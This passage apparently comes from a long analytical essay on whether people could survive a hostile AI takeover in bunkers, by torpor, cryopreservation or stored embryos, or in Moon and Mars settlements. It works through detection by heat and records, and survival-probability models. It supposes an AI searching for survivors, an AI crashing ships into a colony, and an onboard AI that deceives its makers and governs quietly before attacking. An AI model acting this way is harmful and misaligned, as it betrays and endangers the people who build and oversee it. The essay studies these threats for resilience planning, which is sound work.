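Clinics have frozen embryos for decades, and in July 2025 a healthy boy was born in Ohio from one stored since 1994. An embryo is smaller than a grain of sand, so heat and cryoprotectants can reach all of it quickly. A 35-litre laboratory flask can hold thousands of embryos and go about eight months between refills of liquid nitrogen.

Embryos would help a small group of survivors avoid inbreeding. If the five women on an otherwise male submarine each carried six donated embryos over the years, the thirty children could have sixty unrelated genetic parents. Daughters could carry more embryos later. But pregnancy would be dangerous without a hospital, and the women might not want to spend so much of their lives pregnant.

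Storing embryos with no adults is much more speculative. Turchin and Green suggest that submarines built after 2050 might carry artificial uteruses, with robots to build the refuge and a limited AI to guide recovery. In a 2017 experiment in Philadelphia, doctors kept premature lambs alive in fluid-filled bags for up to four weeks, but no device can carry a human embryo to birth. With no adults present, robots would also have to feed, comfort and teach the children for many years.

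A further step would be to store only genetic data. A human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so one ordinary hard drive could hold thousands. Engraved on a durable disk, the data would need no power and give off no heat. But a genome cannot grow into a person by itself. Whoever found the disk would have to build three billion pairs of DNA letters, put them into a living egg cell and find a womb. Humans able to do this would probably already have a thriving civilization, so the disk would restore the species only if its finders were not human.

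### Who has proposed this

Little has been written about using these methods to survive an AI catastrophe. Researchers on torpor mostly discuss spaceflight, surgery and rescue from mines, caves or submarines. Researchers who cryopreserve kidneys want to help the more than 100,000 Americans waiting for an organ. According to SciTechDaily, German hopes that whole organisms might one day sleep through a long space journey or wait for a cure. There seems to be no published design for a refuge that would keep people asleep through an AI takeover.

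The closest thing to a list of these ideas is a chart, *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* (Turchin, 2014, updated until 2017). Plan A is to prevent a catastrophe, and Plan B is to survive it in refuges. Plan C is to preserve information about humanity in underground hoards, long-lasting disks, stores on the Moon, frozen brains and messages containing DNA. A future civilization, perhaps an alien one, might then bring people back. Turchin ranks the later plans below Plan A and thinks they give only a small chance of survival. The chart describes each idea in a few words, without explaining how it would work.

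Some prominent writers on AI risk, including Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have signed up for cryonics, mainly as insurance against ordinary death. One argument in online discussions of surviving AI is based on the same reasoning, that a dying patient has a small chance of survival with cryonics and none without it.

This reasoning applies poorly to an AI takeover. Many advocates of cryonics expect that advanced AI will eventually work out how to revive patients. If that AI turns hostile, the patients lose their most likely means of revival and the staff who refill the nitrogen. Patients also cannot legally enter storage until they have died, and German and colleagues note that their experiments do not reproduce the damage that happens around death. Being frozen with today's methods would kill a healthy person.

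### Are sleepers harder to find?

Hibernating people would be harder to detect in some respects, because they would not cook, talk, open hatches or call relatives. They would also give off less heat. A refuge with a small reactor and 150 people would release about 195 kilowatts of heat if they were awake and eating stored food, but about 49 kilowatts if torpor cut every need by three-quarters.

| What the refuge holds | Heat it must hide |
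|---|---|
| 150 people awake | about 195 kilowatts |
| 150 frozen bodies | about 84 kilowatts |
| 150 people in bear-like torpor | about 49 kilowatts |
| 150 frozen heads | about 8 kilowatts |
| Thousands of embryos | under 0.1 kilowatts |

These rough estimates suggest that frozen bodies may be no harder to detect than people in torpor, because making liquid nitrogen uses so much power. Only heads, embryos and data are inconspicuous. An AI that looked only for heat would probably miss a flask of embryos in a cellar.

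An AI might find frozen people through records. Cryonics organizations publish their addresses, keep lists of members, and store most of the people they have frozen in a handful of buildings. A secret store would still need nitrogen equipment, medical supplies and specialists, and paying for these would also leave records.

Sleepers would also be unable to respond to danger unless someone stayed awake to keep watch. A submarine crew, by contrast, can leave when it hears a drone, and people in a mine can block a leaking air duct or abandon an entrance. Large dormitories would be especially vulnerable because a single fault that takes an hour to repair could kill everyone inside.

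An equipment breakdown would be less dangerous to people under light sedation than to people who were frozen. The sedative dexmedetomidine wears off within hours, so sleepers would wake up if the pump delivering it broke down. Frozen people would begin to thaw within months of a nitrogen plant breaking down, and nobody could save them.

### Who wakes the sleepers

A timer is the simplest answer, but it would have to run on a guess about how long the AI would last. Suppose a failing system runs for *L* years on average, and the store lasts *F* years on average before it breaks down or the AI finds it. If both risks stay constant, the chance that the sleepers wake after *t* years to find the AI gone is

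*P* = e^(−*t*/*F*) × (1 − e^(−*t*/*L*))

Waking too early means meeting the AI, and waking too late means that the store has probably failed. The best compromise is

*t* = *L* × ln(1 + *F*/*L*)

| Average life of the AI | Average life of the store | Best time to wake | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30 years | 14 years | 47% |
| 10 years | 100 years | 24 years | 72% |
| 30 years | 100 years | 44 years | 50% |
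| 100 years | 100 years | 69 years | 25% |

These chances look quite good, but they hold only if revival works and the sleepers guessed *L* correctly when they chose their revival date. No date is safe if the AI can maintain itself indefinitely.

The best reason to prefer torpor to freezing is that a watch crew could adjust to what it learned. Like people in any bunker, though, the crew could infer little from radio silence. A machine could keep watch instead, as in Turchin and Green's plan, but it would need to stay off every network and run for decades without new parts. If its processors failed at 8% a year, the rate used earlier for a data centre, about one in 4,000 would still work after a century. Spares that stayed switched off should last longer.

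If enough people survived outside to rebuild civilization, they or their descendants might revive the frozen people, but that could take thousands of years. The liquid nitrogen keeping the bodies cold would run out within the first year unless an automatic plant kept producing it. Frozen embryos would have the same problem, and only data would be easy to store for that long. The rescuers would also have to find the site. A beacon would help them, but it would also help the AI if it were still running, and rescuers might never find a perfectly hidden site.

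The AI itself might preserve people. In *AI 2027*, the AI keeps scans of dead people's brains for future study or revival. An AI with a slight motive to spare humans might freeze them so that it could put off housing them. Growing food under lamps for eight billion people would take about 80 terawatts, while keeping them frozen would take about 1.5, at 190 watts each. An AI trying to expand quickly could spare 1.5 terawatts much sooner than 80, and it could work on revival later.

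The AI might never wake people who are hibernating or cryopreserved, or it might wake them for experiments. Unlike someone in a bunker, who can at least refuse to open the door, a frozen person cannot refuse to be revived, and neither can someone whose brain the AI has scanned.

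## Settlements on the Moon, on Mars and in space

In 2012 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, visited Elon Musk's rocket factory. Musk told him that rockets to Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. The best account of their conversation is Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), because it quotes Hassabis on the record.

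In other versions, Hassabis's reply is sharper. In an interview quoted by the blog New Savanna (2025), the investor Peter Thiel recounts Hassabis telling Musk that "my A.I. will be able to follow you to Mars". In the New York Times' version, quoted by Gizmodo Australia, Hassabis says the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them there. Hassabis brings up AI in all three accounts, although people often retell the story as if Musk had offered Mars as a refuge from it. Musk made the connection himself later. In the spring of 2023, Isaacson heard him wonder how much time was left to build a self-sustaining colony before AI destroyed civilization on Earth.

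Musk answered the objection in a July 2026 post, quoted in Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026). He wrote that he had always known that dangers from Earth would also threaten Mars, but argued that the difficulty of travelling between the planets reduces the danger. That may be true of some hostile AI systems, but it depends on how they would travel and what the settlers had brought with them.

### Where the plans stand in late 2026

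Nobody lives on the Moon or Mars, and Musk's dates for getting there have slipped repeatedly. In 2016 he suggested that a Mars landing was possible by 2018, and he later moved the date to 2022, according to Scientific American (2026). In 2025 he planned to send five uncrewed Starships, the largest rockets his company SpaceX makes, to Mars in the late-2026 launch window. Basenor reported in July that the window would pass without a mission. By then Starship had flown 13 times, with eight successes.

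On 8 February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to "a self-growing city on the Moon". CNN's *Musk clips his Mars settlement ambition, aims for the moon instead* (2026) reports his reasoning that ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive two days later, whereas the planets align for a trip to Mars only every 26 months. He thought a lunar city might take less than ten years and a Martian one more than twenty, with work on Mars starting in five to seven years.

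In July, Musk hoped to carry tens of thousands of people to a lunar base within a decade. He called the number rather outrageous, since only about a dozen people have ever been to the Moon (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). In August, after SpaceX's first quarter as a public company, he presented investors with a more commercial plan to build satellite factories there (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*).

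Musk's most recent proposal, made in an interview in December 2026, is to store all of Earth's knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space in case of a natural disaster, a world war or a superintelligence that "goes rogue". Entrevue's *Elon Musk fears global catastrophe and wants to preserve humanity's knowledge* notes that he gave no timeline, budget or technical plan. Such an archive would be far easier to build than a city, but like the genetic data in Turchin's Plan C, it would be useful only if somebody came to read it.

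### Why a second settlement might help

The general argument is that two settlements are unlikely to fail at the same time. Suppose each has a 10% chance of dying out in a given century. If the causes are entirely separate, the chance of losing both is only 1%. Usually some of the causes are shared. If a shared cause has probability *c*, and each settlement also has a separate risk *s*, the chance of losing both is

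*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*s*²

With *c* and *s* both at 5%, each settlement still has a risk of about 10%, but the chance of losing both is now 5.2%. The second settlement roughly halves the risk, but would cut it to about a tenth if the settlements' risks were independent.

For an asteroid impact or a nuclear war on Earth, *c* is close to zero. Distance also protects well against a pandemic, because a trip to Mars takes longer than most diseases take to cause symptoms. A Martian settlement could therefore be an excellent refuge from a virus designed by terrorists with an AI's help, if it could then survive without Earth. For a hostile AI, however, *c* may be most of the total.

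Critics doubt that the settlement could survive without supplies from Earth. MobyGeek's *Elon Musk Pivots* mentions the worry that a catastrophe on Earth could stop the supply ships and so kill a young colony. Even the lunar factories would depend on Earth, because SpaceX would still ship them chips and some other materials, according to Fortune (2026). A colony that relied on such shipments would fail a few years after Earth did.

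Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children on Mars, where gravity is 38% of Earth's, or on the Moon, where it is 17%. Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX’s Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* calls human reproduction on another planet an untested assumption. If the assumption is false, the settlers might live out their lives safely but have no descendants.

Another objection, made by Kelly and Zach Weinersmith in *A City on Mars* (2023), is that even a ruined Earth would be a better place to live than Mars. Air pressure on Mars is less than 1% of Earth's, the average temperature is about −63 °C, the soil contains toxic salts, and people on the surface would receive roughly a hundred times the radiation dose that is usual on Earth. After a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, survivors on Earth could still breathe the air. Anyone who can build a sealed, self-sufficient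 town on Mars could build one much more cheaply in Antarctica or under a mountain.

This seems right for nearly every catastrophe that leaves the Earth's atmosphere in place. It fails if an AI's industrial expansion boils the oceans, but an AI growing that fast would probably soon spread to the Moon and Mars too.

### How many people a colony needs

Estimates of the smallest workable colony run from 22 people to 100 million, mostly because they answer different questions.

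*An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello et al., 2023) simulated a mining settlement whose members had different personalities and coped differently with stress and accidents. The smallest group that stayed viable, defined as keeping at least ten people, started with 22. The model assumed that the habitat already existed and that ships kept arriving from Earth.

Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, assumed that ships had stopped arriving. His model compares the hours of work that survival requires with the hours people have. Each person needs to work fewer hours as the group grows, because people can share much of the work. For example, one furnace or water plant can serve everybody. In Salotti's example for Mars, the required and available hours are equal at 110 people. The result depends on how much work the settlers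 can share and how simply they are willing to live.

Musk has long estimated that a city would need about a million people and roughly a million tonnes of cargo to survive if the ships stopped coming. The science fiction writer Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that keeping today's technology going takes at least 100 million people, because it depends on so many specialists.

| Estimate | People | Supplies from Earth | What the settlers must be able to do |
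|---|---|---|---|
| Arguello and colleagues | 22 | Continue | Run an existing base and get along |
| Salotti | 110 | Stop | Make basic necessities with simple industry |
| Musk | about 1 million | Stop | Run a complete industrial city |
| Stross | at least 100 million | Stop | Maintain all of today's technology |

The lowest figure is irrelevant to a refuge because it assumes supplies from Earth, which a catastrophe would cut off. Salotti's figure is more relevant but looks optimistic. Settlers on Mars couldn't fall back on farming and firewood when their machines broke, as survivors on Earth could. They would suffocate unless they could replace every pump, seal and control chip that keeps their air breathable. That suggests a population much closer to Musk's number, unless the colony has a very large store of spare parts.

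Sending a million tonnes of cargo to Mars for a settlement of a million people would take 10,000 landings at 100 tonnes per ship. Over twenty years, with about nine launch windows, some 1,100 ships would have to leave in each window, not counting those carrying passengers or fuel. Musk has spoken of cutting the price to about $100,000 a tonne, at which the freight would cost $100 billion. By comparison, NASA paid about $243 million to launch Perseverance, a rover weighing about one tonne. The News International's *Elon Musk’s Mars colonization dream faces reality check from Nobel laureate* (2026) reports on a recent challenge to Musk's hope of settling Mars within a century.

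SpaceX's plans rely on robots, which could reduce the number of settlers needed. But the more work the robots do, the more the settlers depend on them, which is a drawback in a refuge from AI.

### Space bunkers

The philosopher Phil Torres, who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, has proposed a more modest option, space bunkers. A bunker only has to keep a small group alive until they can return to Earth, so it doesn't need a million people or its own chip factory. Torres otherwise criticizes space colonization, and has argued that widely separated civilizations couldn't trust one another and might go to war.

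A bunker in open space would need far more mass for shielding than for food. In a rough design for 150 people, thirty years of dry food weighs about 1,000 tonnes, or ten Starship loads. A 1975 NASA study allowed about 4.5 tonnes of shielding per square metre to protect permanent residents from cosmic rays. At that rate, a cylinder 20 metres wide and 40 metres long, which gives each person about 84 cubic metres, would need some 14,000 tonnes of shielding, or 140 loads. The cylinder would also have to spin, because people lose bone in weightlessness and the longest single spaceflight so far lasted only 437 days. Crews in torpor might eat less, but they would need just as much shielding.

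Burying the bunker under a few metres of lunar soil would solve the shielding problem. In either place, the occupants would need spacecraft that still worked after thirty years in storage and could land without help from the ground.

Settlers would have one real advantage over people in a mine. They could watch Earth's cities, lights and factories through a good telescope without sending any signal, and so might learn whether the AI was still running. Seeing nothing move or give off heat for ten years would be much stronger evidence that it had stopped than radio silence.

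### Following by ship or by radio

Distance delays a hostile system by very different amounts depending on what has to make the trip.

| | To the Moon | To Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Radio or laser signal | 1.3 seconds | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Spacecraft | 2 to 3 days | 6 to 10 months |
| Wait for a launch window | about 10 days | up to 26 months |

The range for Mars combines Musk's figure of six months with NASA's estimate of seven to ten months, both given in BGR's *Elon Musk Has Shifted SpaceX's Focus From Its Mars Base* (2026). If an AI took over just after a launch window had closed, no ship on an ordinary route would reach Mars for two and a half to three years, though a more powerful rocket could leave at other times.

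A delay this long could save the colony from a failing AI system. An AI that lost its power grid and launch sites within a year would never get a ship to Mars. Musk's argument works best in this case, although the colony would still have to live without Earth from then on.

Three years would be a short reprieve from an AI that could maintain itself. Settlements in airless or nearly airless places are fragile, and the AI could destroy a town on Mars by crashing the ships that had carried the settlers there. One or two ships might be enough. A 100-tonne ship that didn't brake would hit Mars at about 5.7 kilometres a second, with the energy of nearly 400 tonnes of TNT.

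Software can reach Mars much faster than a ship can. In 2024 a NASA experiment sent data by laser at 25 megabits a second across 226 million kilometres, about the average distance to Mars. At that rate, a large AI model of one terabyte would take a little under four days to arrive, and a working colony would probably have faster links. The bottleneck that ships face would therefore limit only a rogue AI's hardware, although Basenor suggests it would limit the AI itself.

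A signal is harmless, however, unless a computer accepts it and has the processing power to run the program it carries. An AI could not reach a colony by radio if the colony switched off its receivers, but settlers would find it hard to know when to do this. In *AI 2027* the AI governs smoothly for months before it attacks, and during that time settlers would have good reason to keep accepting its medical advice, engineering designs and software updates.

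### The AI the colony runs on

An AI might not have to follow settlers into space, because they would probably have brought it with them. Mars is too far away for real-time control from Earth, and the settlers would be too few to monitor all the equipment themselves, so computers on site would have to run the air, water and power.

Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, says that under present plans "the robots build the settlement before the humans show up" (Zimmerman, 2026, *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year*). He expects the robots to depend on centralized computing in satellites instead of each carrying a capable AI. SpaceX has applied to launch 100,000 such satellites. Fortune (2026) reported in February that SpaceX had merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, and planned data centres in space.

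This arrangement makes common-cause failure very likely, because a hostile AI that controlled the satellites would also control the lunar robots, which could open an airlock. A base on the Moon would be next to the AI's own factories, and signals from the AI's main computers would reach it within a second or two. Mars is too far away for robots to take moment-to-moment instructions from Earth, so a Martian colony would need its own processors. These would give it a chance of independence, but only if their software is trustworthy.

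Cutting the link would not remove hidden goals from an AI already on board. Jebari's crews pose a similar problem, since they might bring an infection in with them. The colony would have to stop importing AI before anyone on Earth built a system capable of deceiving its makers. By late 2026, it may be too late to be confident that no such system exists.

Settlers could instead run life support on simple control programs that people can read and test, as engineers did on spacecraft for decades. They would then lose much of the AI labour that was supposed to make a small colony possible. A town of a million people might cope with that loss, but Salotti's 110 settlers might not, because they already have no hours to spare.

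### Heat against a cold sky

On Earth a refuge can lose its heat to rock, groundwater or the sea. In open space the only way to lose it for long is to radiate it. An ideal radiator of area *A* at absolute temperature *T* gives off

*P* = *σAT*⁴

where *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.

If a refuge for 150 people grows its own food under lamps and has to lose about 4.7 megawatts of heat, it needs about 10,200 square metres of radiating surface, an area larger than a football pitch. This assumes the radiators are at 27 °C (300 kelvin), where each square metre gives off about 460 watts.

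At a distance *d* the heat has spread over a sphere, so the amount reaching each square metre of a telescope's mirror is

*F* = *P*/(4π*d*²)

From 150 million kilometres away, the distance between the Earth and the Sun, the refuge's heat would amount to 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts per square metre. Astronomers usually measure brightness at a single wavelength, in janskys. At 12 micrometres, near the peak for a radiator this warm, the refuge would measure about 49 millionths of a jansky. The James Webb Space Telescope can detect roughly 1 millionth of a jansky in an exposure of just under three hours. WISE, a much smaller telescope that mapped the whole sky in 2010, could detect only sources brighter than about 1,000 millionths of a jansky.

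| | Stored food | Food grown under lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Heat to lose | 195 kilowatts | 4.7 megawatts |
| Radiating surface at 27 °C | about 425 square metres | about 10,200 square metres |
| WISE could detect it from | about 7 million km | about 33 million km |
| Webb could detect it from | about 210 million km | about 1 billion km |

The last distance reaches beyond Jupiter's orbit, so existing telescopes are sensitive enough. Finding the refuge is harder, because Webb's infrared camera sees only a tiny patch of sky at once, and covering the whole sky at that exposure would take about 20,000 years. An AI would do better with many wide-angle telescopes like WISE, which it could presumably build in its own factories.

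It would also have to recognize what it had found. A sphere with the same radiating area would be 57 metres across, and an asteroid of that size near the Earth's orbit is about as warm as the radiator. There are probably a few hundred thousand such asteroids. A refuge among them might be mistaken for one, at least until it corrected its course or a second telescope found that it reflected sunlight differently. It would be easier to identify in the main belt, where asteroids are more than 100 °C colder than the radiator.

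Colder radiators would be harder to detect, but halving their absolute temperature multiplies the area they need by 16 and requires a refrigerator, which produces more heat. The occupants could also place a cold screen between the radiators and Earth, but this works only if every telescope is on Earth's side of the screen.

### Whether burying a base helps

On the Moon, burying a base protects people from radiation but traps their heat. Loose lunar soil conducts heat perhaps two hundred times less well than solid rock, so a base under a few metres of it needs radiators on the surface. Diviner, an instrument on a NASA orbiter, has mapped the Moon's temperature since 2009 in patches of about 160 by 320 metres. At night, when the ground near the equator falls to about −173 °C, a patch there gives off some 290 kilowatts of heat. Even a refuge that relied on stored food would add two-thirds to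 that, and one that grew its own food would make the patch give off about 17 times as much heat as its neighbours.

The occupants could store the heat during the two-week night and release it by day, when the ground is hotter than boiling water and would mask it. Storing the heat of the smaller refuge would take about 1,200 tonnes of water warmed by 50 °C, plus heat pumps to release the heat at noon. Another way to hide the heat, as on Earth, would be to build tunnels several kilometres long in solid bedrock, but digging them would leave a spoil heap.

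Mars is a better place to hide heat, because parts of it have thick glaciers under a layer of debris. Warming a kilogram of ice from −60 °C and melting it absorbs about 450 kilojoules. The 195 kilowatts from a refuge with stored food would melt about 14,000 tonnes a year, or about 400,000 tonnes in thirty years, equal to a cube of ice less than 80 metres on a side. The larger refuge would melt about ten million tonnes, still a small part of a big glacier. A base inside the ice could therefore hide its heat for decades, if the roof held and the meltwater did not cause the ground above to sink.

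Other traces would be harder to hide. NASA's orbiter at Mars has photographed rovers and their wheel tracks, and an orbiter at the Moon photographed the Apollo astronauts' footpaths about forty years after they made them. Wind gradually covers tracks on Mars, but the Moon has no wind to cover them. The base would also have needed heavy cargo ships, and people could have seen each launch and somebody would have calculated each flight path. If an AI had planned those flights or run the robots that dug the tunnels, it would already have the base's coordinates.

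## The assumptions compared

Every scheme for surviving a hostile AI must meet much the same conditions. People must live through the first attack. After that, either the AI must have no reason to look for them, or it must be unable to find them through records or sensors. Their supplies must last until the danger is over, and they must then be able to come out. The table lists what would have to be true for each scheme to meet these conditions.

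| Scheme | Survives the first blow | Left no usable records | Evades sensors | Is not sought | Lasts long enough | Can emerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunker | The crew is already inside | No rotating crews or traceable purchases | Stored food, with heat lost into rock | The AI ignores people who cannot harm it | The danger ends within about 30 years | Land nearby is still fit to farm |
| Submarine | The boat is at sea | The AI cannot count missing boats from naval files | The boat stays slow, deep and quiet | The AI ignores armed vessels | The danger ends within months, or five years for a converted boat | A safe shore, and enough women aboard |
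| Island | Germs and drones do not reach it | Impossible, because islands are on maps | Impossible, because houses and fields show from above | The islanders look harmless and nobody needs their land | The climate stays livable | People already live outdoors |
| Bioshelter | People seal it before the germ arrives | No traceable purchase of filters | Hard, with fans running in an ordinary building | The AI ignores people who bought filters | The danger ends within about a year | The germ dies out outdoors |
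| Torpor | People are asleep in a shelter beforehand | As for a bunker, and no medical orders | Easier than for a waking crew | The AI ignores sleepers | Researchers turn two weeks into years | A watch crew picks the right moment |
| Cryopreservation | The store is intact | No member lists or nitrogen deliveries | Feasible for heads and embryos | The AI has no use for the bodies | The cooling never stops | Somebody is able to revive them |
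| Colony | The AI on board is not hostile | Impossible, because people track launches | Heat hidden in ice or rock | The AI fears no rival in space | The colony can live without Earth | Settlers can have healthy children there, or return |

No scheme does well in every column. Islands do badly on hiding but well on endurance, and bunkers are nearly the opposite. Records are the hardest weakness to correct afterwards, because a crew can switch off its lights but cannot delete purchase orders stored on other people's computers.

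Some desirable features also conflict. Baum and colleagues want a refuge to be accessible, so that people who are outside when the catastrophe begins can still get in. But those people have to know where it is, and any of them could reveal its location.

### What each scheme could outlast

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, classify risks by how they reach the last survivors. A vector risk travels with people, as a pandemic does. A habitat risk makes the environment unlivable, and an agency risk comes from someone deliberately trying to reach everybody. In these terms, a pandemic made with AI's help is a vector risk, an indifferent system is mainly a habitat risk, a searching system is an agency risk, and a failing system is a temporary agency risk.

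Shelters look most attractive against vector risks. They may work less well against agency risks because, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out, a deliberate attacker can anticipate survival plans and respond to them. Most of the plans are public, so an AI could, for example, read Jebari's advice on choosing a mine and first target the mines that fit it.

| Scheme | AI-assisted disaster | Searching system | Indifferent system | Failing system |
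|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunker | Yes | Unlikely | Only if the surface stays livable | Yes, if it stops within about 30 years |
| Submarine | Yes, for months | No | Only if some land stays livable | Yes, if it stops within months, or five years for a converted boat |
| Island | Yes | No | Only if the climate stays livable | Yes, if its machines cannot get there |
| Bioshelter | Yes, for about a year | No | No | Only if it stops within a year |
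| Torpor | Perhaps, if it can last for years | Unlikely | Only if the surface stays livable | Perhaps, if it can last for years |
| Cryopreservation | Embryos only, with women to carry them | Unlikely | Unlikely | Embryos only, with women to carry them |
| Colony | Yes, if it can live without Earth | No | Only until the AI's industry arrives | Yes, if it can live without Earth and its own computers are safe |

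People could use the first four schemes now or within a few years, and all four could work against an AI-assisted disaster. None offers a good chance against a capable system that keeps searching for survivors. The bunker is rated "unlikely" and the submarine "no", mainly because a bunker can stay closed for longer and nobody has a complete list of bunkers.

### The chain of conditions

A refuge fails if it fails any test that it cannot avoid. Its chance of success is therefore a product:

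*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

Here *p*₁ is the chance that a refuge survives the first blow, and each later term is the chance that it passes the next test, given that it passed the earlier ones. The other four tests are having left no usable records, evading sensors, lasting long enough and emerging safely. If all five chances are 50%, the product is about 3%. It rises to 33% if they are all 80%, and to 59% if they are all 90%.

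Multiplying the chances of passing each test can easily give too low a result, because passing one test is often evidence that a refuge will pass the next. Suppose half of all shelters are badly hidden and have a 10% chance of escaping discovery each decade, while the other half are well hidden and have a 90% chance. Half of the shelters last the first decade. Of those, 90% are well hidden, so 82% last the second decade too. The chance of lasting twenty years is therefore 41%, whereas multiplying 50% by itself gives 25%.

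The chain also assumes that the AI is looking. If there is a 50% chance that it is not, records and sensors matter only in the other half of cases, and the result becomes

0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.8%

That more than doubles the chance of success without any change to the refuge. The AI's motives, which the occupants can't control, may therefore matter as much as the thickness of the walls.

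Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly write the probability of extinction as a product, *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that a risk causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. A refuge changes only *e*. If everyone would otherwise die, a refuge with a 3% chance of success lowers *e* from 100% to 97%, which reduces the risk of extinction by 3%, whereas halving the chance of a takeover would halve that risk.

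They recommend comparing relative changes and asking which of the three probabilities people can halve the most times. Because returns diminish, they expect that a large enough budget is best spread across prevention, response and resilience. Comparing relative changes also helps in designing a refuge. If a bunker has a 10% chance of having usable records and an 80% chance of having enough food, guaranteeing the food would improve its prospects by a quarter. Raising the chance of usable records to 40% would quadruple them.

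### Refuges that are ready too late

A chain of this kind describes a refuge that already exists. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, adds the time it takes to build one. The model is for settlements in space, but the reasoning applies to any refuge. Let *f*(*t*) be how likely the catastrophe is to happen at time *t*, and *q*(*t*) the chance that the settlement would be ready by then and survive what followed. Over a period *T*, the settlement reduces the risk of losing everyone by

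Δ*p* = ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*

Turyshev's example assumes a 1% chance of catastrophe over a century, spread almost evenly. A settlement that was ready at once and had a 90% chance of surviving would cut the risk by 0.90 percentage points. If it took thirty years to build, it would cut the risk by only 0.63 points, because it would not be ready for a catastrophe in the first thirty years.

The danger from AI may not be spread evenly over time. If 80% of it fell within the next thirty years, the same settlement would remove only 18% of the risk, compared with 63% in Turyshev's example. This would favour schemes that are ready sooner, such as inhabited islands, submarines already at sea, and shelters a family could assemble in a garage. Turyshev also warns that a few years' notice is too short for a building project that takes decades. The plan leaves out routine human torpor as speculative.

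Turyshev compares the cost and effectiveness of a settlement with those of an alternative, which could be prevention or a refuge on Earth. In one example, the settlement's extra cost is a thousandth of the value people put on avoiding the loss, and the alternative has a 50% chance of working. A settlement with a 90% chance of working is then worth the extra money if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.25%. If the settlement has only a 60% chance, the threshold is 1%. If it is no more likely to work than the cheaper alternative, there is no reason to build it for survival. If an AI is searching for survivors, a town on Mars may well be no more likely to work than a well-hidden mine.

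### When one failure takes every refuge

Building more refuges seems an obvious way to improve poor odds. If twenty refuges each have a 5% chance of lasting and they fail independently, the chance that at least one lasts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

But the 5% may instead be the chance that all twenty refuges survive because of a single fact, such as the AI's sensors being unable to detect people through 100 metres of rock. The chance that any refuge lasts is then still 5%, however many people build. On average one refuge survives in both cases, but independent failures usually leave only one or two, if any, while a shared fact leaves either all twenty or none.

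This matters for the size of the surviving population. Suppose each refuge holds 150 people, as Jebari proposed.

| Refuges that last | People alive | If failures are independent | If one shared fact decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 150 | 64% | 5% |
| At least 2 | 300 | 26% | 5% |
| At least 3 | 450 | 8% | 5% |
| At least 4 | 600 | 2% | 5% |
| All 20 | 3,000 | practically zero | 5% |

Independent refuges are much better if 150 people can restart the species. If it takes a few thousand, as Vermeer thinks, twenty independent refuges with such poor odds would almost certainly save too few people, and the best hope would be that hiding in rock works.

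If an AI is searching for refuges, their risks are better described as shared. All the refuges face the same sensors, archives and decision about whether to search at all, and the AI can learn from each one it finds. In 1943 Germany lost seven of the ten large submarines it had built to supply other U-boats. The submarines were far apart in the Atlantic but used the same codes, and some were lost because the Allies were reading the messages that arranged their meetings.

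An AI-assisted disaster is closer to the independent case. One shelter may have a leaking filter, another may let in an infected relative, and a third may close its door in time, and none of this affects the others. Shared causes remain even here. Twenty shelters might have bought filters from the same faulty batch, or the germ might persist outdoors until everyone's food ran out. If the chance that a shared fact decides is *s*, the chance that at least one refuge lasts is

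*P* = *s* × 5% + (1 − *s*) × 64%

which is 35% when *s* is one half.

Building more refuges of the same kind does little to protect against shared causes of failure. In Turyshev's example of robots maintaining a settlement, making repairs eight times faster made losses only 1.36 times rarer, because some faults also disabled the spare robots. Building different kinds of refuge helps more. If all mines survive or fail together, with a 5% chance of survival, then building twenty of them still gives only a 5% chance. Five mines, five submarines, five islands and five shelters of a fourth kind give a 19% chance that at least one kind survives, if each kind has an independent 5% chance. Industrial expansion would remove that advantage, because an overheated planet would eventually kill people in every kind of refuge.

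### Coming out

As the AISafety.info article suggested for remote peoples, an AI might leave survivors alone only until they began to rebuild civilization. They would not know how much rebuilding it would allow, and might find out only by going too far. It might tolerate villages but attack the first steelworks, or it might not attack until they built a chip factory.

Rebuilding from 150 people to a million would also take about 440 years at 2% growth a year. Fields, smoke and, later, electric light would make the survivors easier to see with each generation. If the AI had a 1% chance each year of noticing and attacking them, they would have about a 1% chance of reaching a million.

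Farmers could try to stay under cover whenever drones were near, but then they would have less time to work. Turyshev calculates that a waste-treatment plant that can't run for ten days in every 35 needs 1.4 times its normal capacity to keep up. Farmers who hid for ten days in every 35 would likewise have to do 35 days' work in 25, which would be hard at harvest time.

*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats recovery as movement between states, from a struggle for survival through preindustrial and industrial society to settlement of other planets and stars. Civilization can collapse several times along the way. After an ordinary disaster, being able to try again improves the odds. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, three attempts would give an 88% chance overall. But if an AI destroyed every industrial society and ignored villages,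 one of these steps would have no chance of success, however many times people tried.

Recovery is uncertain even if no AI interferes. Beckstead cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argued that advanced technology depended on scientific and industrial habits that arose in Europe and might otherwise never have arisen anywhere. If Mokyr is right, the survival of isolated forest peoples would not guarantee that industrial civilization would return.

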